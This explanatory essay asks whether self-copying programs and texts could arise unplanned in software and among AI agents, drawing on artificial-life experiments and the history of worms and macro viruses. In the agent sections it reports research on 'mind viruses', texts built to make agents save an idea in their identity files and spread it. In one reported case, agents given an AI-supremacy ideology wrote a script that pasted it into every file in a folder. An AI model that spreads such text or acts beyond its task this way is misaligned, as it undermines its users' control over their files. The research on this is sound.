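# Whether self-copying programs and texts could arise unplanned among software and AI agents

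## What a replicator is and what "unplanned" means

A self-copying program makes copies of itself when it runs. A self-copying text gets its readers to copy it, as a chain letter does by promising luck to everyone who sends it on. Most known examples had an author who meant them to copy themselves. But researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes inside computers, have seen self-copying programs appear in pools of random code that nobody had written to copy anything. Could the same happen in ordinary software, or among AI agents, the language-model systems that now run programs and read one another's messages?

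The answer depends heavily on what "replicator" and "unplanned" mean. Several processes look like copying but aren't. "Unplanned" can describe a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help) that spread more than its author intended, or a program that had no author.

### Replicators and natural selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene". He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). This definition is very broad. In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that on a loose reading of "copy" even human thumbs qualify, since each generation has thumbs that resemble the last generation's.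 By his own test, Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X had a part in producing Y that is responsible for the similarity. Thumbs fail the second condition, because a parent who loses a thumb still has children with two. A photocopied page meets it, because although the machine does the copying, the words on the copy are there because they were on the original.

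The photocopier also helps answer a common objection, that no program really copies *itself* because the computer does the copying. The geneticist Richard Lewontin said much the same of genes, which depend on a cell's proteins to copy them. Godfrey-Smith accepts the point and thinks "replicatee" would often be the better word. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) extends the point to software by comparing viruses, which need a host, and people, who need a mate and food, with self-replicating programs, which need an interpreter to read and run their code. If needing outside help disqualified something as a replicator, there would be no replicators. A pattern's substrate is the medium that runs or reads it, and so does the copying. This may be an interpreter or operating system for a program, and a person or language model for a text.

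For programs and texts, "replicator" needs a narrower definition than Dawkins's. Here it means a pattern that causes copies of itself, where the copies can cause further copies and inherit changes.

The part about inheriting changes is there because of natural selection, which needs three things:

- reproduction;
- variation that offspring inherit;
- differences in reproductive success that the variation helps to cause.

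Biologists divide this list in various ways, and Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) compares several. In his own summary, he insists on the causal link in the last item. If one variant leaves more offspring by luck, the population changes, but selection has not acted on that variant. Similarly, if a text spreads because a celebrity happened to repost it, its wording may have played no part.

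Hintze's experiments show a minimal form of inheritance. His replicators are tiny language models. Each one writes out a string of code, its "genome", and that code trains the next model to write out the same string. He followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. Of the 60, 43 were exact copies of their parent, and the other 17 all had errors that stopped them working, because almost any change to working code breaks it. So he added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the interpreter ignores. One descendant had "evs." in place of "ever" inside a comment and still worked, and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling.

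Copying fidelity is the share of copies that keep what the next copy depends on. The misspelled genome therefore counts as a faithful copy, because nothing depends on the comment. Low fidelity ends a lineage. A pattern copied perfectly can still spread, but it cannot evolve, as Hintze says of a language model that duplicates its own file. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can happen without replicators in any strict sense, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. This matters for texts, because readers tend to pass them on in their own words.

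### Three things that look like replication

A fire inherits almost nothing, although it spreads, grows and can die out like a replicator. How it burns depends on the fuel and wind where it is now, not on whether a match or lightning started it. It is a self-sustaining loop, meaning activity that keeps triggering itself whether or not anything is inherited. In software, two mailboxes with automatic replies can form such a loop by answering each other all night. One can tell a loop from a replicator by changing something partway along and checking whether the change is passed on. If someone alters a phrase in a chain letter, the letters copied from it will have the altered phrase. The mailboxes will send their stock replies whatever the last message contained, unless the replies quote it, in which case the loop has begun to carry text that could replicate.

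Attractors, which are harder to spot, are outputs that a system drifts to from many starting points because of its own biases, without copying them. For example, thousands of people write "definately". Some may have picked it up from others, but most get it from the sound of the word. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, used this distinction to argue against treating ideas as if they were genes. One item can lead to a near-identical one without inheritance, if the information that makes them alike did not come from the first. One person's yawn sets off another's, for instance, but the second person already knew how to yawn. *Inference versus imitation in cultural creation* similarly argues that faithful copying is the exception in culture, and that people constantly reshape ideas in ways that fit the human mind.

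Two tests can distinguish a replicator from an attractor. The first is to start the system from unrelated points with no contact between them. If the same output still appears, it didn't have to be copied from one to another. The second is to make an arbitrary change to the output and see whether it persists. A replicator passes the change on, whereas with an attractor the change disappears as the system returns to the output it was already tending toward.

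Replicators are hardest to distinguish from attractors in language models, because every running instance of a model has the same biases. Finding the same odd phrase in a thousand agents' files doesn't show that any agent got it from another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes texts built to get AI agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Talk of consciousness, persistence and "resonance" kept appearing in these texts, largely regardless of the idea being spread. Although the texts were designed as replicators, their shared style looks more like an attractor.

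Spam is easy to rule out as a replicator. A million people may receive the same message, but one sender made all the copies, and if that sender is shut down, the copying stops. Recipients of a chain letter copy it themselves, so once the letter is out, removing the first sender makes no difference.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces. A carrier is anything that holds the pattern and can pass it on, such as a computer, an agent or a person.

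The threshold for sustained spread is R = 1. One carrier produces an average of R new ones, those produce R² between them, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R). Counting itself, one carrier leads to an average of two carriers at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9, which might look like an outbreak for a while before it ends. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, but at exactly 1 each carrier only replaces itself on average, and chance eventually ends the chain. Above 1, spread can sustain itself until the pattern runs short of new hosts, though many chains still die in their first few steps.

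For agents that meet and exchange messages, R is roughly the number of others a carrier meets multiplied by p, the chance of passing the pattern on at each meeting. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore put the threshold at 1/p meetings, so if one meeting in five succeeds, a carrier has to meet more than five agents. This threshold assumes that the agents a carrier meets do not already have the pattern, and that p stays the same from one transmission (one "hop") to the next. Because p can change if a text becomes less effective as agents rewrite it, they measured p separately at each hop.

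R does not measure how fast individuals reproduce. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual in a population splits into two, type A every day and type B every two days. Both types have an R of 2, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

A high R does not show that something is a replicator either. A forest fire is not a replicator, but it can have an R well above 1. Spam has an R of zero however many inboxes it reaches. Calculating R from a rising count can give the wrong answer for an attractor, because its count may rise without any transmission.

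### Language models, agents and their files

*Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, describes a language model, from the user's side, as a function that takes in text and returns text. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them, so the model does not retain what it reads in a conversation. It works from its context, the text available to it as it writes. It also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different outputs. This randomness is a steady source of variation for a text that depends on a model to copy it.

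An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Software around the model carries out commands it finds in the model's output, such as to save a file, run a program or send a message. The results go into the model's context, and the model writes again. This arrangement lets a piece of text have effects outside a chat window.

An agent's context disappears when a session ends, so anything that is to survive has to be in a file. An identity file is one that the agent can edit and whose text is placed in its standing instructions at every start. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, gives each agent an identity file named SOUL.md. If a text arrives in a message and the agent saves nothing, the text is gone by the next session. If the agent saves it in an ordinary notes file, it returns only when the agent opens the notes. If the agent saves it in the identity file, it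 returns at every start, before the agent has read anything else.

Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled their test agents on OpenClaw. They counted an agent as infected only if its files both reflected the text's content and contained directions likely to make the agent spread the text when it next became active. This is close to the definition of a replicator given above. Such a text therefore has two substrates with very different fidelity, because the file system copies it exactly, while the model often rephrases it when writing to another agent.

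### Four grades of "unplanned"

Somebody always designed the machinery. People built the interpreters, the networks and the models, and in artificial-life experiments they built the pool in which random programs meet. "Unplanned" can only sensibly refer to the replicator, and it comes in four grades:

1. Someone designed it to copy, and it spread further than they intended.
2. Someone designed it, and an accident later changed it into something different that still copies.
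3. An AI agent wrote it, and nobody had asked the agent to.
4. It arose with no designer.

A replicator written by a language model still counts as designed if people set out to make it. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the genomes in Hintze's experiments because he asked for them, so they count as designed. The texts in *Mind Viruses* do too. The researchers had a language model produce variants over many rounds and kept those that spread best, so people chose spreading as the goal even though no person chose the final wording.

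Some cases fall between grades. In one *Mind Viruses* experiment, agents that had adopted an ideology of AI supremacy wrote a short program that pasted the ideology's text into every file in a folder. The researchers neither wrote nor requested the program, but they had planted the ideology, which listed propagation among its aims. That makes the program much less spontaneous than one an agent might write during routine work.

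Claims that a replicator had no designer need the most care, because attractors cause the most confusion here. Stenzel and colleagues repeatedly fed language models their own output and found that the text tended to settle into repeating itself. Nobody wrote those texts to repeat, but it is a separate question whether they copied themselves or the models simply tended to produce repetitive text. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that mind viruses could emerge without a designer, but they did not test this.

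Whether self-copying programs and texts could arise unplanned depends on the grade of "unplanned". Computer worms showed decades ago that a designed replicator can spread further than its author intended. Whether a replicator could arise with no designer depends on how often chance produces a pattern that copies itself in a given substrate, and on whether the pattern copies itself faster than its surroundings destroy it. The history of worms is little help in estimating either, since worms had authors.

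## What artificial-life experiments supply and ordinary software withholds

Self-copying programs have arisen by chance many times in pools of short random programs. These pools were very different from an ordinary computer, and whether self-copying programs could arise the same way in everyday software depends largely on those differences.

### Copiers from random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 values a byte can take are instructions in their stripped-down language, and the interpreter skips nearly all the others. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one 128-byte program, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup. Some instructions copy a byte from one place on the joined string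 to another, so a program could overwrite its own code or its partner's. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, copies of one program filled the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this with a file compressor, because a soup full of copies shrinks much more than a soup of noise. The working part of one copier is a short loop that copies a byte, moves the reading and writing positions by one, and repeats. It writes its copy backwards, but the copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

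Copiers also took over in two versions of Forth, an older programming language. In one version, a copier can be just one byte long, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. But none appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write by hand is 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allows a 25-byte copier, but that soup stayed random too. When the researchers placed a hand-written copier in either soup, its copies often took over quickly, which suggests that copiers could thrive there but were very unlikely to arise.

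Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 soups had one in the first 128 rounds, so few copiers can have been there from the start. But a copier may appear and die out long before any takeover. *BFF*, a 2026 follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues, an overlapping group at Google, tested individual programs for the ability to copy, mostly in a slightly different dialect of the language. On average, the first copier appeared after about 5 million tests in the soup, compared with 29 million tests of fresh random strings. Random strings took only 94,000 tests when half the bytes were drawn from the language's instructions and one other useful value.

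Running a soup is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier. Copiers still appeared, though much more slowly, when Knierim and colleagues cancelled every interaction in which a program copied anything. Once a copier exists, it needs interactions to spread, because it has to write itself onto other programs. This corrects the 2024 account of where copiers come from, but not its finding that they take over.

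### What makes a soup hospitable

The experiments share several conditions:

- **Any string can run.** A random string may do nothing useful, but the interpreter will try it.
- **Programs can overwrite each other.** Joining two programs gives each full access to the other's code.
- **A copier is short.** A few instructions are enough.
- **Errors are survivable.** A program that goes wrong stops, and its bytes go back into the soup for another try. A limit on the number of steps ends infinite loops.
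- **Interactions are very many.** If every program meets a partner in each round, 16,000 rounds come to about a billion pairings.
- **Nothing cleans up.** The system never deletes a program, so a half-working copier stays until something overwrites it.

Some of these conditions were deliberate design choices long before 2024. In *The Genetic Language*, Ray (1995) explained the design of Tierra, a virtual computer on which programs evolve from a hand-written copier. He thought ordinary machine code was probably too brittle to evolve because almost any random change would break it. He recommended that the processor skip errors instead of crashing, and that every possible pattern of bits be a valid instruction. Tierra has 32 instructions, whereas Ray put the number of instruction patterns in ordinary machine languages at tens of thousands to billions. Tierra's programs did evolve, but Ray admitted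 that he could not tell which features had helped, because he had tried only one language. He later tested three more, which varied in how well their programs evolved, and still could not tell why.

Copiers can arise without an invented language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran a soup of 16-byte programs in the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, and copiers took over. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, got the same result with 32-byte Z80 programs, in a system that gave programs more chances to interact if they solved mathematical problems. The first copiers to dominate needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, two bytes at a time. Later ones needed only a few bytes to set up a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory.

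Both studies ran their programs on an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, and its details mattered. In the 2024 version, any memory address outside the joined pair wrapped round to one inside it, so a program could never reach forbidden memory. The emulator also placed the stack, where programs put temporary values, at the far end of the joined pair, so an ordinary instruction for storing a value wrote onto the partner program. On a normal computer, the same instruction would write to the program's own stack.

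### What an operating system takes away

In *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation*, Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues ran random bytes on real processors under Linux to learn what an attacker's code would do after a defence had scrambled it. On x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, more than 90% of the runs that crashed did so within six instructions, and none got past 23. On PowerPC processors, 90% of the failed runs lasted fewer than three. The most common error was an illegal memory access, which wrapping addresses had made impossible in the Z80 soup. Some runs jumped into valid code instead of crashing. For strings of more than 45 bytes, fewer than 10% of x86 runs kept going that way, for example by getting stuck in a loop.

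Ordinary programs often do not survive errors. When a program tries an illegal instruction or touches forbidden memory, the processor signals an error and the operating system normally ends the program and frees its memory. Any changes the program had made to its own code in memory are lost. Restarting the program loads the same file as before, so changes do not accumulate from one failed attempt to the next.

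Programs also cannot ordinarily overwrite each other. Under memory protection, the operating system marks whether a program may read, write or execute each block of memory, and the processor enforces these permissions. Process isolation gives each process its own set of addresses, so the same address in two processes normally refers to different places in physical memory. A copying loop from a soup could fill its own process's memory, but then the process would crash.

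To put a copy anywhere else, a program has to make a system call, for instance to write a file, and the operating system checks whether the user has permission. Barrantes and colleagues put the chance that random bytes form a Linux system call, even a meaningless one, at 1 in 65,536 on x86. The chance of two such calls at two given places is about one in four billion. A program that copies itself to a new file would also need the right file name and data, with the calls in the right order. These requirements lengthen the shortest self-copying program as well as isolating it.

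Separating code from data removes the condition that any string can run. Modern systems usually don't execute memory that a program can write to, so the bytes of a photograph or an email do nothing even if they would work as code. This also stops most programs from rewriting their own instructions as they run. Barrantes and colleagues placed their random bytes where the processor would execute them, an advantage that ordinary data doesn't have. A program file must also have a header in a fixed format, or the operating system won't load it.

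Code signing further limits which programs can run. A publisher computes a cryptographic signature from a program's bytes, and the device checks it before running the program. Phones tend to block programs that fail the check, desktop systems often only display a warning, and many Linux systems don't check individual programs at all. An exact copy of a signed program still passes, but a copy with one altered byte fails, so enforced signing blocks inherited changes more than it blocks copying.

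Ordinary computer systems routinely delete leftover programs and data, unlike artificial-life experiments in which nothing cleans up. The operating system reclaims a process's memory when the process ends, and other software empties caches and deletes temporary files. Many data centres regularly replace virtual machines with new ones built from a standard template. A half-working copier could persist in an experiment's soup of programs for thousands of rounds until a chance change completed it, but on a regularly replaced machine it might last only hours.

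The last thing a soup supplies is a large number of interactions in which an untried string runs with a chance to write over another program. On an ordinary computer, this almost never happens. A laptop carries out billions of instructions a second, but nearly all of them belong to existing programs doing their usual work.

### A very small probability, and when to believe it

The 60-byte SUBLEQ copier illustrates the usual probability argument. Each byte of a random string has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the copier's byte at that position, so the chance that all 60 match is 256⁻⁶⁰, or a little under 10⁻¹⁴⁴. If a billion computers had each tested a billion random strings a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ strings by now, and the chance that any of them matched would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

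The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance of randomly generating one particular program. If N different 60-byte strings can copy themselves, the chance of generating any one of them is N × 256⁻⁶⁰, and N may be enormous.

Avida, another virtual world for evolving programs, shows how much this matters. Its programs use 26 different instructions, and its standard hand-written copier was 15 instructions long. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) note in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* that if this were the only copier of its length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. But when *From Entropy to Information* (2015) tested a billion random programs of that length, 58 were copiers, all different. That rate implies that there are about 10¹⁴ copiers of 15 instructions and that the thousand processors would find one in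 about a sixtieth of a second.

C G and colleagues also tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions, about 209 billion in all. They found 914 that copy themselves, and none among the programs of seven instructions. But Avida has built-in instructions that make copying much easier. All 914 copiers contain the same three, which make room for an offspring, copy code into it and split it off. In a language without such instructions, the number of copiers would probably be much smaller.

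The figure of 256⁻⁶⁰ also assumes that a copier has to appear complete, so a string with 59 of the 60 bytes right counts as a failure. In a soup, partial copying can be useful. The one-byte Forth copier copies only itself, but programs that copied whole strings soon developed from it. The early Z80 copiers were chains of instruction pairs, each of which copied two bytes, so even a short piece of the chain could copy some bytes onto a neighbour.

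As a soup runs, some byte values become more common than others. Knierim and colleagues recorded which byte values their soup was writing shortly before a takeover, then drew random strings with those frequencies. About one string in 1.7 million was a copier, compared with one in 29 million when every byte value was equally likely. Self-modification had made copiers about 17 times as common, though a mixture of byte values that the researchers picked by hand produced them even more often.

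The chance of randomly generating a particular 64-byte string is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁴, but about one 64-byte string in 29 million was a copier in the soup language. Using the first figure to estimate the share of copiers would give a combined error of more than 10¹⁴⁶-fold, with the estimate far too low.

The naive figure is less misleading for compiled programs, which a processor runs directly, because half a file-copying routine doesn't usually make half a copy, and a program that fails leaves no altered code for the next attempt. The figure is still too low, since there must be a great many possible compiled copiers too. No copier appeared in the SUBLEQ soups, even though they allowed overwriting, forgave errors, deleted nothing and ran for billions of executions. Their main disadvantage seems to have been that copiers were long and nothing in the soup shifted the mix of strings toward one.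 A conventional operating system has the same disadvantage and lacks most of the soups' advantages.

Working software is less fragile than this might suggest. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) reports that more than 30% of random mutations to 22 programs, including 14 production projects, left the programs passing their tests. *Computational brittleness and the evolution of computer viruses* (Agapow, 1996) also found programs much less brittle than expected. Hintze's original genome was far more fragile because almost all of its code was essential.

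However, these results are about changing a program that already works. They make it more plausible that an existing copier could survive an accidental change, which is relevant to malware, but they don't make it more plausible that random bytes could become a copier. Agapow similarly thought that existing viruses could feasibly evolve, but that a new virus was unlikely to evolve from nothing.

### The sceptical conclusion and its exceptions

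On this evidence, nobody needs to worry that a copier will emerge from random bytes among compiled programs. More computers or more time would make little difference, because ordinary machines almost never execute stray data as code. Even copiers that already work in a soup would be harmless outside it. *Containment*, a page from a proposal for a networked version of Tierra, states that "On any real machine, Tierran organisms are nothing but data." They can run only on a virtual processor that has never existed as hardware. The page compares the chance of their working elsewhere to the chance that spreadsheet data will start replicating.

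A sceptic can go further and argue that the soups make copying too easy to tell us much. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts program soups with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one simple rule. In cellular automata, the replicator's own structure contains the machinery that builds the copy, whereas in a soup much of that machinery is in the interpreter. *From Entropy to Information* gives the extreme case, in which a single letter means "replicate the entire sequence it is in" and copiers would be very easy to find. The designers of a soup can choose how closely it resembles that case. Operating system designers have spent decades making such copying harder, because a program that can freely overwrite others is a security hole.

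This is a strong argument about compiled programs. It is weaker wherever software runs what it reads, and a lot of everyday software does.

Scripts, which are text files that an interpreter reads and carries out, are the simplest case. The processor executes the interpreter, which reads the script as data, so the ban on executing data doesn't stop the script from running. A signature on the interpreter doesn't cover the script. Copying a file may take a single short command, and the script usually has all the permissions of the person who ran it. Some scripting languages also tolerate errors. A command shell normally goes on to the next line after a command fails, whereas Python won't run any of a file that contains a syntax error. Scripts therefore allow copiers to be short and sometimes to survive errors. Random bytes are still unlikely to work, because most random text is not a valid command.

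Macros are small programs stored in documents and spreadsheets, which people regard as data. Office software runs them, sometimes as soon as the file opens. If a macro can edit other documents, it can put its own code into them, so documents can overwrite each other much as programs do in a soup. Barrantes and colleagues stated that their defence could not stop macro viruses, because it scrambled only machine code. Microsoft Office now blocks macros by default in files from the internet, which restores some of the separation between code and data.

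Code can reach many machines through package installation. Programmers build software from packages that other people have published, and a package manager downloads each one along with any other packages it requires. Some package managers let a package run commands during installation, so one new release can run on thousands of machines whose owners never looked at it. But as with spam, all the copies come from a single publisher. For the code to replicate, an installed copy would have to publish or alter another package, which would normally require someone's account credentials.

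Code that a language model writes and a computer then runs departs furthest from the assumptions behind 256⁻⁶⁰, because its bytes are far from random. Knierim and colleagues made copiers about 300 times as common just by changing how often each byte value appeared. A code-writing model favours working programs much more strongly than that, and programs routinely read a file and write it somewhere else.

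Isolation still matters for generated code, but how isolated the code is depends on how people set up the system. Hintze ran the code from his tiny models in a sandbox, where it had no network access, could not start other processes and could write only to its own directory. An agent doing ordinary programming work often needs to install packages, start programs and edit a shared project, so its users may allow much of what Hintze blocked. Such an agent can run new code and change files that other programs will read, but that alone does not provide a soup's huge number of interactions or its lack of clean-up.

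## Computer worms and viruses: designed origins and accidental changes

People have been running self-copying programs on real computers for more than forty years. These programs were designed, but they have made vast numbers of copies, and antivirus companies have kept samples of many of them. The samples provide evidence about how often accidents turn a designed program into a different one that still copies itself, and whether such accidents ever add up to a program that spreads better.

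Some of these programs are worms, and others are viruses, which copy themselves into other programs or documents and reach new machines when people share the infected files.

### Worms that spread further than intended

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had more than 100 computers on one network, many of them idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes "worms", programs that ran across the idle machines. Each worm consisted of "segments", one per machine, which exchanged status reports. When one segment went silent, the others found an idle machine, which restarted over the network and loaded a copy of the program from an existing segment. Shoch and Hupp intended a worm to replace lost segments without adding extra ones.

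One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked. They had built in a stop signal, which ended all worm activity, but 100 machines around the building had crashed by then.

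If they were right about the cause, the corrupted program crashed each new machine before that machine could pass anything on, so the crashed copies had an R of zero. The damage came from segments still running elsewhere, which kept sending out copies to replace the lost ones.

Worms could also grow without any corruption. If someone disconnected the two halves of the network while a two-segment worm had one segment in each, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement. Reconnecting the network then left two worms. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and a "worm watcher" program that could shut down any worm that grew too large. After that, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

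The Morris worm, which Robert Morris released on 2 November 1988, did much more damage. The Internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). The worm broke into computers through flaws in their software. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford) reports that it reached thousands of machines and disrupted normal activity for days.

Morris had tried to keep his worm from piling up on the same machines. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and skipped it if the answer was yes. But Morris feared that administrators would protect their machines by faking that answer, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a yes.

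This rule slowed the build-up of copies but did not limit it. Suppose every machine within reach already has a copy, and each copy contacts seven machines an hour. Each copy still adds one more every hour, so the total doubles hourly until the machines are too overloaded to continue. The build-up required no copying error, because the program ran as Morris had written it.

### Word viruses that changed by accident

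Accidental change was much more common among macro viruses, which infect documents. They appeared in 1995, and *Big Macro Attack* reports that they accounted for 80% of virus attacks on the companies in a 1997 survey. *Macro Viruses* (1999), a three-part series in the antivirus journal Virus Bulletin, put the number of known macro viruses at about 5,000 by September 1999. When someone opened an infected document in Microsoft Word, the virus typically copied its macros into the "global template", a file that Word loads when it starts, and from there into other documents.

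The antivirus researcher Dave Chess writes in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that machine-code viruses hardly ever changed by accident in the field. Such a virus depends on nearly every byte, so a random change usually breaks it. Macro viruses often survived damage, and Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives several reasons. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a corrupted line did no harm unless Word reached it. Many virus writers included an instruction to ignore errors and carry on. They also tended to paste the same copying code into several macros, probably out of laziness, so a virus could lose one macro and still spread.

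Chess reports over 70 variants of one virus, NPAD, and says that simple corruption produced virtually all of them. About half of NPAD's 100 lines were a payload that rarely ran, so damage there didn't affect copying. The count is believable, because researchers gave each new variant the next letter or pair of letters, and Muttik (1999), in the last part of the *Virus Bulletin* series, mentions one called WM/Npad.BV, which would be the 74th. The cause is harder to check, because Chess doesn't explain how he distinguished accidents from tampering.

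*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) gives a much larger figure. It says that an error in Word created thousands of macro virus variants, but cites no source. Only about 5,000 macro viruses were known in 1999, so this one error would have created a large share of them, unless most of the variants were never catalogued.

Some viruses lost parts of themselves in a predictable way. Because of a bug, a virus called Rapi left some of its macros behind when a user saved a file with one particular command. The reduced virus still spread and soon lost more macros. It then stayed at three macros per infected document, down from the original seven. Muttik calls such viruses "devolving" and notes that some reduced versions could no longer copy themselves.

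Antivirus programs sometimes created new viruses by accident. Bontchev describes a virus called Dzt, which had two macros on an infected system. If Dzt reached a system that already had the common Concept virus, it overwrote one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. An antivirus program that could detect only Concept would then delete Concept's macros by name, including the one from Dzt, and leave Dzt's other macro behind. That macro could spread on its own, so it was a working virus. Bontchev says many products on the market would have produced it.

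Viruses also picked up macros from each other, because Word copied macros by name. If another macro with the same name had replaced one of a virus's own, the virus copied the replacement into every document it infected. Antivirus researchers called this "snatching". Some variants of a virus called Showoff carried a macro originally from the Rapi virus. Another virus, Cebu, copied every macro it found, and one of Bontchev's customers discovered that it had spread Microsoft's own antivirus macros through all his documents. Later copies inherited the snatched macros, so the viruses acquired heritable changes that nobody had planned.

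Microsoft then accidentally translated viruses into another programming language. Word 97 used a new macro language and automatically converted the macros in older documents when it opened them. Microsoft estimated that the converter worked about 90% of the time, according to Virus Bulletin. As a protection, the converter did not convert several of the most common viruses, but a widely distributed test version lacked this protection. *The Macro Virus infestation* reports that the test version probably converted Wazzu.A, a virus that moved words around in documents, and that the converted virus was on Microsoft's own website within weeks of Word 97's release.

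Bontchev notes in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that about a thousand viruses existed in the old language when Word 97 came out. But by June 1998, a list of viruses in circulation, compiled from researchers' reports, included only five converted ones. Bontchev suggests that this was because few organisations had upgraded, Microsoft's protection stopped the most common viruses, and encrypted viruses couldn't copy themselves after conversion. Microsoft also released an update that stopped converted viruses from spreading.

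### Viruses that infected worms

Two complete pieces of malware could also combine by accident. Some viruses attach themselves to any program file they find, and a worm is a program file. If both are on the same computer, the virus may infect the worm, and the worm then carries the virus to other machines. In *Virus infects worm by mistake*, Botezatu (2012) reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender found 40,000 such hybrids among 10 million files. In one of them, the virus Virtob had infected the worm Rimecud, which spread through file-sharing programs, USB drives and chat messages.

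Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) applied the same rate, 0.4%, to an estimated 65 million malware samples worldwide and got about 260,000 hybrids. The estimate assumes that the company's pool was typical. It also counts files, not separate accidents, so one successful hybrid could account for thousands of the files. A virus found inside a worm may have infected it on the last computer the worm reached, so finding them together doesn't prove that they travelled together.

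A worm that copies its infected file also copies a virus that the worm's author never intended it to carry. It is unclear whether this makes the worm more successful. A news report, *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012), pointed out that Bitdefender had offered no evidence that such hybrids did more damage than the two programs would do separately. The virus plausibly benefits, since worms are usually better at moving between computers than viruses are.

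### Why changing its appearance isn't evolution

Many viruses are designed to change. A polymorphic virus alters its appearance each time it copies itself, so that antivirus programs cannot recognise it by a fixed sequence of bytes. Bontchev describes macro viruses that inserted lines with no effect or gave their variables new random names. Ször and Ferrie recall in *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001) that polymorphic viruses written for DOS, the operating system that most PCs ran before Windows, put an end to some antivirus scanners. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body.

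Iliopoulos and colleagues call this mutation-like scrambling "cryptic variation" because it doesn't change what the virus does. An antivirus program that recognises a virus by its behaviour can catch a million differently scrambled copies as easily as one.

Another problem is that a virus that scrambles itself passes on the scrambling code its author wrote, but not the particular result. If one copy happens to get variable names that a scanner misses, its offspring will get new random names and lose the advantage. By contrast, later copies keep accidental corruptions like those in NPAD.

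Some accidental changes have helped viruses avoid detection. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a machine-code virus called CIH, in which corruption altered a piece of code that wasn't needed for copying. The new version still spread, and most scanners missed it. Natural selection could act on a heritable advantage like this. However, Iliopoulos and colleagues don't say how far the new version spread compared with the original, so we can't tell whether selection did act on it.

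### Attempts to make malware evolve

In 2008, Iliopoulos and colleagues first presented their analysis of why malware hadn't evolved new abilities. At the time, they believed that people had designed every new virus they knew of. Malware already copied itself, and antivirus programs destroyed some copies and missed others, but the researchers argued that malware lacked a good supply of changes in what it did.

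Their main explanation was that machine code breaks too easily. Programs evolve best when 10% to 40% of mutations make no difference to survival, because a lineage can then accumulate harmless changes until a useful combination appears. They estimated that on ordinary PC processors, only a fraction of 1% of a program's code can tolerate mutation. *Software Mutational Robustness* found that over 30% of mutations left ordinary programs passing their tests. The two figures seem hard to reconcile, but viruses tend to be short and compact, as Chess points out, so a larger share of their code matters. Passing a set of tests is also an easier standard than continuing to spread.

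They therefore proposed that evolving malware would have to borrow complete, working pieces of code from its surroundings instead of changing individual bytes. Most borrowed pieces would do nothing useful, but they would be fatal less often than byte changes. With enough copies and generations, they thought, new abilities would become "an expected result rather than an improbability".

Iliopoulos and colleagues' argument was theoretical, and they didn't build such a program. Their best evidence that complex abilities could evolve came from artificial-life programs and bacteria. In one experiment, bacteria evolved to feed on a new substance after about 31,500 generations, which they estimated a computer virus could go through in weeks. But malware lacks the advantages these experiments provided. A laboratory kept the bacteria alive throughout, while the artificial-life programs used languages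 designed to tolerate mutation, and experimenters rewarded them for useful behaviour.

Attempts at evolution in working code have been limited. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a virus called Zellome as one of several failures. In *Taking the redpill*, Sperl (2011) tried artificial evolution in the native code of PC processors, but acknowledged that his experiment had almost no natural selection. He thought malware in the wild would face much stronger selection because antivirus programs constantly remove it. He may be right, but strong selection doesn't help if almost all the variants are broken.

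### How much the absence of evolved malware proves

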